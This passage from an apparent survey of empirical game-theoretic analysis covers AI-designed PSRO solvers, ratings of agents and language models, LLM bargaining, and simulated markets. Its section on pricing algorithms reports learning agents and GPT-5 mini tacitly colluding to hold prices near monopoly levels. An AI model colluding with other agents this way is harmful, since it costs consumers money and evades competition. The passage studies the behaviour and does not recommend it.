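Human researchers designed all the solvers described so far. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) instead used AlphaEvolve to design solvers. AlphaEvolve uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score well. It started with the equal-weights solver and could change both the training solver and the evaluation solver. Programs were scored by exploitability after 100 rounds of PSRO on four small games (versions of Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, Goofspiel and liar's dice). The researchers then tested the result on 14 other games.

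Every best response and payoff in these experiments was exact, so differences between solvers could not come from sampling error or unlucky training, which complicate most studies of PSRO.

The winning program, SHOR-PSRO, combined a regret-minimising procedure with a bias towards the single best strategy, and changed its settings as the search went on. Li and colleagues removed its parts one at a time and found that the regret-minimising core accounted for most of its performance. They then wrote a much simpler solver, PM-PSRO. At each step it calculates what each of a player's strategies would earn against the opponents' current mixture, subtracts the average, and adds the difference to a running total. It then plays the strategies with positive totals in proportion to those totals. If three strategies would earn 5, 4 and 0 at the first step, the differences from the average are 2, 1 and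 −3, and the next mixture is 2/3, 1/3 and 0. After at least 1,000 steps, PM-PSRO returns the average of its mixtures.

Both solvers were among the top three in all 18 games and had the lowest exploitability in 12. When extreme results are left out of the average, the simpler solver had about 13% lower exploitability than SHOR-PSRO on the test games and 9% higher on the training games. The more complex SHOR-PSRO had evidently overfitted the four training games. Both also beat the established solvers on thousands of randomly generated games with three to five players.

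SHOR-PSRO has its own evaluation solver, so the comparison does not follow the rule of Wang, Ma and Wellman. Some of its advantage could come from choosing a better mixture of the strategies it found, rather than finding better strategies. One ablation isolates the search. Li and colleagues kept SHOR-PSRO's evaluation solver but also used it for training, and exploitability was about 3.6 times as high. The training solver therefore matters a great deal, but this test does not compare it with human-designed training solvers.

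The solvers come from a single run of AlphaEvolve and have no convergence guarantee. Exact calculation also limited the tests to games with fewer than 350,000 information states, far fewer than the millions in the games of Rudolph and colleagues. It is unknown whether the gains hold when a neural network has to learn the best responses.

### Strategies written as code

A second DeepMind project replaced the oracle but kept the solver. In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes each new strategy as a program. Its prompt contains the rules of the game and either the code or a summary of the opponents in the current equilibrium mixture. In the simplest version, the model writes the program in one attempt. In the second, it revises any program that loses to the mixture, up to ten times. The third uses AlphaEvolve to search for the program that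 scores best against the mixture.

Hennes and colleagues tested the method in 1,000-round rock-paper-scissors matches against 43 programs from past competitions. They define "exploitability" more narrowly than the other studies do, as the loss to the most damaging of the 43 opponents. The aggregate score is the average return minus that loss.

| Method | Average return | Exploitability (43 opponents) | Aggregate score |
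|---|---|---|---|
| Code, AlphaEvolve | 50.5 | 25.2 | 25.4 |
| Code, step-by-step revision | 159.8 | 37.7 | 122.1 |
| Code, single answer | 130.2 | 66.7 | 63.5 |
| Standard PSRO with neural networks | −108.9 | 423.2 | −532.1 |
| Contextual regret minimisation | 164.8 | 16.3 | 148.5 |
| Language model choosing every move (70 billion parameters) | 201.0 | 45.8 | 155.2 |

The gap between 25.2 and 423.2 is less impressive than it looks because standard PSRO did much worse than random play, which breaks even on average against any opponent. Its networks had evidently trained badly. Contextual regret minimisation, an older learning method whose scores come from a 2023 study, did better than every code-writing version on both exploitability and the aggregate score.

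AlphaEvolve's average return is low because it optimises against the current equilibrium mixture. Weak opponents have little or no weight in that mixture, so learning to exploit them does little or nothing to improve its score. The prompt still needed information about opponents, and without it the worst loss rose to 614.2.

A practical advantage of code is that analysts can read what a new strategy does. The best rock-paper-scissors program runs 32 predictors of the opponent's next move and gives most weight to those that have recently been right. Such a program also takes little computation to run once written, whereas a language model that chooses every move must be called 1,000 times per match. Hennes and colleagues acknowledge that the model had probably seen rock-paper-scissors strategies in its training data.

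In matches of 100 hands of Leduc poker, the AlphaEvolve version had the best aggregate score, 44.9, compared with 39.8 for a near-exact equilibrium strategy and −45.0 for standard PSRO. It earned more than the equilibrium strategy by exploiting a player that always calls. The test included only three opponents, and the AlphaEvolve version's worst result was a loss of 4.4 to the equilibrium strategy. The equilibrium strategy is fixed and not designed to exploit weaknesses, so an opponent trained specifically to beat the AlphaEvolve version might win considerably more.

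## Studies of existing AI agents and simulated markets

Researchers often apply EGTA to existing agents, such as chess programs or language models. They run the agents against each other and build a meta-game, an empirical game in which each strategy is a whole agent. They usually do this to rank the agents, and the ranking can change depending on which agents they include.

### Ranking agents without double counting

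The simplest way to rank agents is by their average payoff against the others. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, every strategy beats one opponent and loses to the other, so all three average zero. If a second copy of rock joins the pool, paper beats both rocks and loses to scissors, so its average rises to +1/3. Scissors loses to both rocks and beats paper, so its average falls to −1/3. Paper now ranks first, although the strategies themselves are no better or worse than before.

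Real leaderboards have the same weakness. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Chatbot Arena, where members of the public submit prompts and two language models compete to give the better answer. Anyone could raise a model's score by submitting many similar prompts that it handles well.

One remedy is to rate each strategy against equilibrium opponents. Jordan and colleagues proposed such a measure, NE-regret, in 2007. It is the best payoff a player could get against opponents who play a Nash equilibrium, minus the strategy's own payoff against them. In the three-bidder auction, where everyone bids 0.3 in equilibrium, the NE-regret of bidding 0.5 is 51.5 − 44.2 = 7.3, and that of bidding 0.7 is 22.6.

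In rock-paper-scissors with two copies of rock, players in equilibrium still choose rock a third of the time in total, however they divide that third between the copies. All four strategies earn zero against such an opponent, so they all have an NE-regret of zero, just as the original three do without the copy. A rating with this property is called clone-invariant, meaning that adding a copy of a strategy changes no existing rating and the copy gets the same rating as the original.

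A game can have several equilibria, and a strategy may have a different NE-regret for each. Nash averaging, which Balduzzi and colleagues proposed in 2018, produces the same ranking as NE-regret but always uses the equilibrium that spreads probability most evenly, which here gives each rock a sixth. This works in two-player zero-sum games, where every equilibrium gives a player the same payoff. In other games, equilibria can differ greatly, and adding a copy of a strategy can change which one Nash averaging uses.

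### Deviation ratings

Marris and colleagues extend clone invariance to games with any number of players and any mix of shared and conflicting interests, using coarse correlated equilibrium in place of Nash equilibrium. In this setting, a coordinator draws a strategy profile at random from a known distribution and tells each player what to play. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player would gain on average by ignoring the coordinator and committing to one fixed strategy before the draw. A strategy's deviation gain is the average change in a player's payoff from committing to it.

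The ratings come from a repeated calculation:

1. Find the distribution that makes the largest deviation gain of any strategy as small as possible.
2. Take the strategies whose gains cannot go any lower, and fix those gains as their ratings.
3. Repeat for the remaining strategies, holding the fixed ratings in place, until every strategy has one.

Each round is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves efficiently. Different distributions can give the same answer, but the ratings are unique and never above zero. Copying a strategy doesn't change the ratings, because the copy adds only a condition that the original already imposes. In two-player zero-sum games, the method gives the Nash averages minus a constant.

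In one prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 2 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a lone defector earns 3 while the cooperator earns nothing. Committing to defection gains a player 1 whenever the coordinator would have said "cooperate". The largest gain from committing to an action therefore reaches its minimum, zero, when the coordinator always tells both players to defect. Against a defector, committing to cooperation lowers a player's earnings by 1. Because the ratings measure individual advantage, defection is rated 0 and cooperation −1, even though both players would be better off if both cooperated.

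Marris and colleagues used the method to rate language models on LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks, using data from August 2024. In their three-player game, two players each choose a model and the third chooses a task. Each model player earns its model's score on the task minus the rival's, and the task player earns the size of the difference, which rewards choosing tasks that separate the models. Four models tied for first place: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had different strengths; for example, Claude did well at generating code and Gemini at summarising.

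The tie is useful to someone choosing a model only if the 18 tasks cover that person's needs. Clone invariance corrects for duplicated tasks but cannot make up for missing ones. The ratings also depend on the invented task player, whose aims need not resemble any real user's. Marris and colleagues compared their ratings with those from other formulas, which does not test whether the tasks cover a user's needs or whether the task player's aims match the user's.

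They did test whether ratings from a restricted game are useful in the base game. They rated eight random policies per player, replaced the worst quarter with new random policies, and repeated the process, measuring at each step how far the surviving group was from equilibrium in the base game. In a zero-sum game, both average scores and deviation ratings brought the group closer to equilibrium. In a general-sum game, only deviation ratings did. This is direct evidence on whether restricted-game ratings carry over to the base game, but it comes from only two games.

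### α-Rank and the chess checkpoints

α-Rank, which Omidshafiei and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses simulated evolution instead of an equilibrium. In its simplest form, everyone in a population uses the same agent until one member switches to a different one, like a mutation. The newcomer either dies out or takes over, and it is more likely to take over if it does well against the resident agent. The parameter α controls how much success matters. The sequence of takeovers is a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. An agent's score is the share of time the population spends using it in the long run. Analysts raise α until the ranking stops changing.

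α-Rank is not clone-invariant, meaning that adding a copy of one strategy can change the scores of the others. Suppose α is so high that a newcomer takes over if it beats the resident and dies out if it loses. In rock-paper-scissors, the population then moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, and each strategy scores 1/3. With a second copy of rock, paper scores 2/5 and the other three strategies score 1/5 each. Scissors scores less than before because either rock can now replace it, so the population leaves it twice as quickly.

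Wellman and colleagues apply α-Rank to 56 versions of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, saved throughout its chess training. The payoffs are the win rates between pairs of versions. A version from 99.4% of the way through training came first with a score of 0.39, and the next three were from after 93%. But more training did not always produce a higher-ranked player, as the version from 86.4% came fifth with 0.05, ahead of several later ones, including those from 88.8%, 90.3% and 93.3%.

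Chess has exact rules, so the simulator is the real game and the only doubt is about the opponents. All 56 are versions of one program, so the ranking would hold for chess in general only if success against them predicted success against other players, which the survey's example does not test. Wellman and colleagues suggest using such rankings to choose versions for closer study.

### Language models that bargain

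With language models, an agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions. Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues presented a meta-game of this kind at a 2025 workshop, in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*. Their agents negotiate how to divide a set of items that each side values differently. The study covers nine language model variants, agents trained by reinforcement learning, and hand-written strategies. It treats each language model as a "meta-strategy", a rule that turns a prompt describing the situation into a way of negotiating.

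Smithline and colleagues found the equilibria of this game and used them to evaluate the agents on regret, total welfare and envy-freeness (neither side would prefer the other's share). They estimated uncertainty by bootstrapping. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o had the best balance of welfare and fairness and were the hardest to exploit. A rigid hand-written strategy named Tough exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models, so the findings depended partly on which opponents the study included.

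The ranking applies to real negotiations only if models behave much the same under the prompts people use there. Smithline and colleagues partly tested this by varying the amount of strategic guidance in the prompt, and found that more guidance reduced blatant mistakes. Bootstrapping cannot show whether behavior depends on the prompt, because it measures only the error from running a limited number of negotiations.

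The ranking may not apply to newer models either. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 5,000 negotiation games, including some about allocating items, with over 30 models. More capable agents increased the total value of the deals but also took more from weaker counterparts. An agent's results therefore depend on how capable the other side is, and both sides have changed since 2025.

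Results for models do not automatically apply to people. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people with several language models in the same bargaining games. The two groups achieved similar total gains but traded in different ways, so a model could match people's overall results and still be a poor substitute for a human opponent.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present *CoopEval*, a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation in social dilemmas. They also build a meta-game over six language models and score the models with replicator dynamics and deviation ratings.

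### Collusion among pricing algorithms

Pricing algorithms may learn to keep prices high without any agreement between the sellers who use them. Calvano and colleagues showed this in a 2020 simulation, but their two algorithms took about 1.5 million rounds to settle on collusion. Both algorithms also had the same settings, and a seller free to choose its own algorithm might prefer one that undercuts a cooperative rival.

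*Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) models that choice as a meta-game. Two sellers set prices repeatedly in a simulated market. Each starts with a policy it has already trained and adapts it during play. A meta-strategy combines a type of starting policy with a speed of adaptation.

Most of the experiments use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of how much each price is worth in each situation. Luo and colleagues trained 1,000 policies in 500 pairs, then sorted the policies by how well they did with their training partners and against an opponent trained to exploit them. "Colluding" policies did well with their partners but were easy to exploit, "robust colluding" policies did well on both measures, and "less colluding" policies achieved little collusion even with their partners. Adding policies with random starting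 values brought the number of meta-strategies to ten. In the meta-games, the researchers did not match a policy with its training partner, because the two might already have learned to cooperate.

The measure of collusion is

collusion index = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The profit measure is 0% when sellers compete fully and 100% when they earn as much as a monopoly would. Luo and colleagues sampled 40 meta-games, ran each from 100 starting points, and measured the results after 10,000 rounds, or about three months of trading if prices change every 15 minutes.

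When both sellers had a production cost of 1, collusion was an equilibrium. In one equilibrium, both used a colluding policy with fast adaptation, and the index was about 70%. In another, they randomised over three colluding and robust colluding meta-strategies, and the index was about 50%. In a separate comparison, policies trained together could exceed 80% with little or no further adaptation, so prior coordination can strengthen collusion considerably.

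Changing the assumptions weakened the result. Collusion fell when both sellers' costs were 0.8, because undercutting became more profitable. It no longer persisted when one seller's cost was 1 and the other's was 0.8. In equilibrium, the lower-cost seller then always used a less collusive policy. Calvano and colleagues had found an index of 75.9% with an even larger cost gap, but their sellers could not choose different algorithms.

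The starting values also affected the results. Q-learning can begin with high estimates, as if the rival will probably cooperate, or with lower ones. When sellers could choose between the two, an optimistic, fast-adapting colluding policy narrowly had the highest average score. The equilibrium again favoured different strategies. It contained only robust colluding policies with lower starting estimates, and the sellers colluded less.

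Luo and colleagues also tested UCB (upper confidence bound), an algorithm that favours prices with high or uncertain estimated profits. UCB sellers colluded more than Q-learners, but this result depended on leaving out one strategy, a Q-learner with random starting values. When the researchers added it, it became part of the equilibrium, even though most other Q-learning strategies beat it.

A smaller test used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, with six combinations of prompt and past history, four possible prices and 50 rounds. The resulting game had two pure-strategy equilibria, both with profits close to full collusion. In both, the model had earlier played against an opponent that rewards cooperation. Without history, it usually charged the competitive price. GPT-5 nano mostly went straight to the competitive price whatever its opponent did. An earlier study had found collusion with similar prompts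 and no history, but Luo and colleagues could not repeat that study because the models were no longer available.

The finding can apply only to real markets that resemble the simulated one, where two sellers know each other's costs and face a fixed demand formula. Luo and colleagues varied the costs, the number of rounds, the starting values and the learning rates. Collusion persisted when they used a finer set of learning rates, so it did not depend on both sellers happening to choose the same rate. They leave for future work uncertainty about a rival's costs and broader competition between different types of algorithm. The experiments support the claim that collusion can be a rational choice in some simulated markets, but they do not estimate how common it is in real ones.

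### Spoofing in financial markets

Repeating the analysis across many versions of a simulator can show whether a conclusion depends on one setting. Wang and colleagues did this in a 2021 study of spoofing, which means placing orders without intending to trade in order to mislead others about supply or demand. According to Wellman and colleagues, the study used 18 configurations of a simulated market, which differed in the number of traders and in the market's random features. Each configuration had one version with a manipulator and one without, for a total of 36 games.

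Wang and colleagues looked for equilibria among the trading strategies in each of the 36 games and compared how well spoofing worked, how accurate prices were and how much traders gained overall. Using equilibria let them account for how ordinary traders change their strategies when a manipulator is present. With fixed strategies, they would have measured only the immediate damage.

Comparing the 18 configurations shows whether the effects of spoofing depend on the market's size or random features. Only data on real trading could show whether the simulated traders respond to other people's orders as real traders do. This matters because a spoofer can deceive only traders who pay attention to those orders.

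### Choosing the rules

In empirical mechanism design, the analyst must solve a new empirical game for each candidate set of rules, because players may change strategy when the rules change.

Vorobeychik and colleagues published the first study under that name in 2006. It examined the first supply-chain contest of the Trading Agent Competition, in which the competing programs had bought far too many supplies. To test whether a higher storage cost would prevent this, the researchers built an empirical game for each of several possible costs. Higher costs reduced buying, but no cost they considered reasonable reduced it enough.

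The simulator in this study was unusually close to the situation of interest, because the contest was itself a simulation. The conclusion still depends on future entrants using strategies like those in the empirical games. A team that found a profitable way to buy less could change the equilibrium, and testing more values of the storage cost with the same strategies would not reveal that.

Jordan and colleagues faced a similar limit in 2010, when they studied how reserve prices (minimum bids) affected a search engine's revenue in the competition's advertising auction. For each reserve price, they found a new equilibrium among the best programs from the tournament. Their analysis allows advertisers to switch between existing programs, which were written for the original rules. In a real auction, advertisers could also write new ones.
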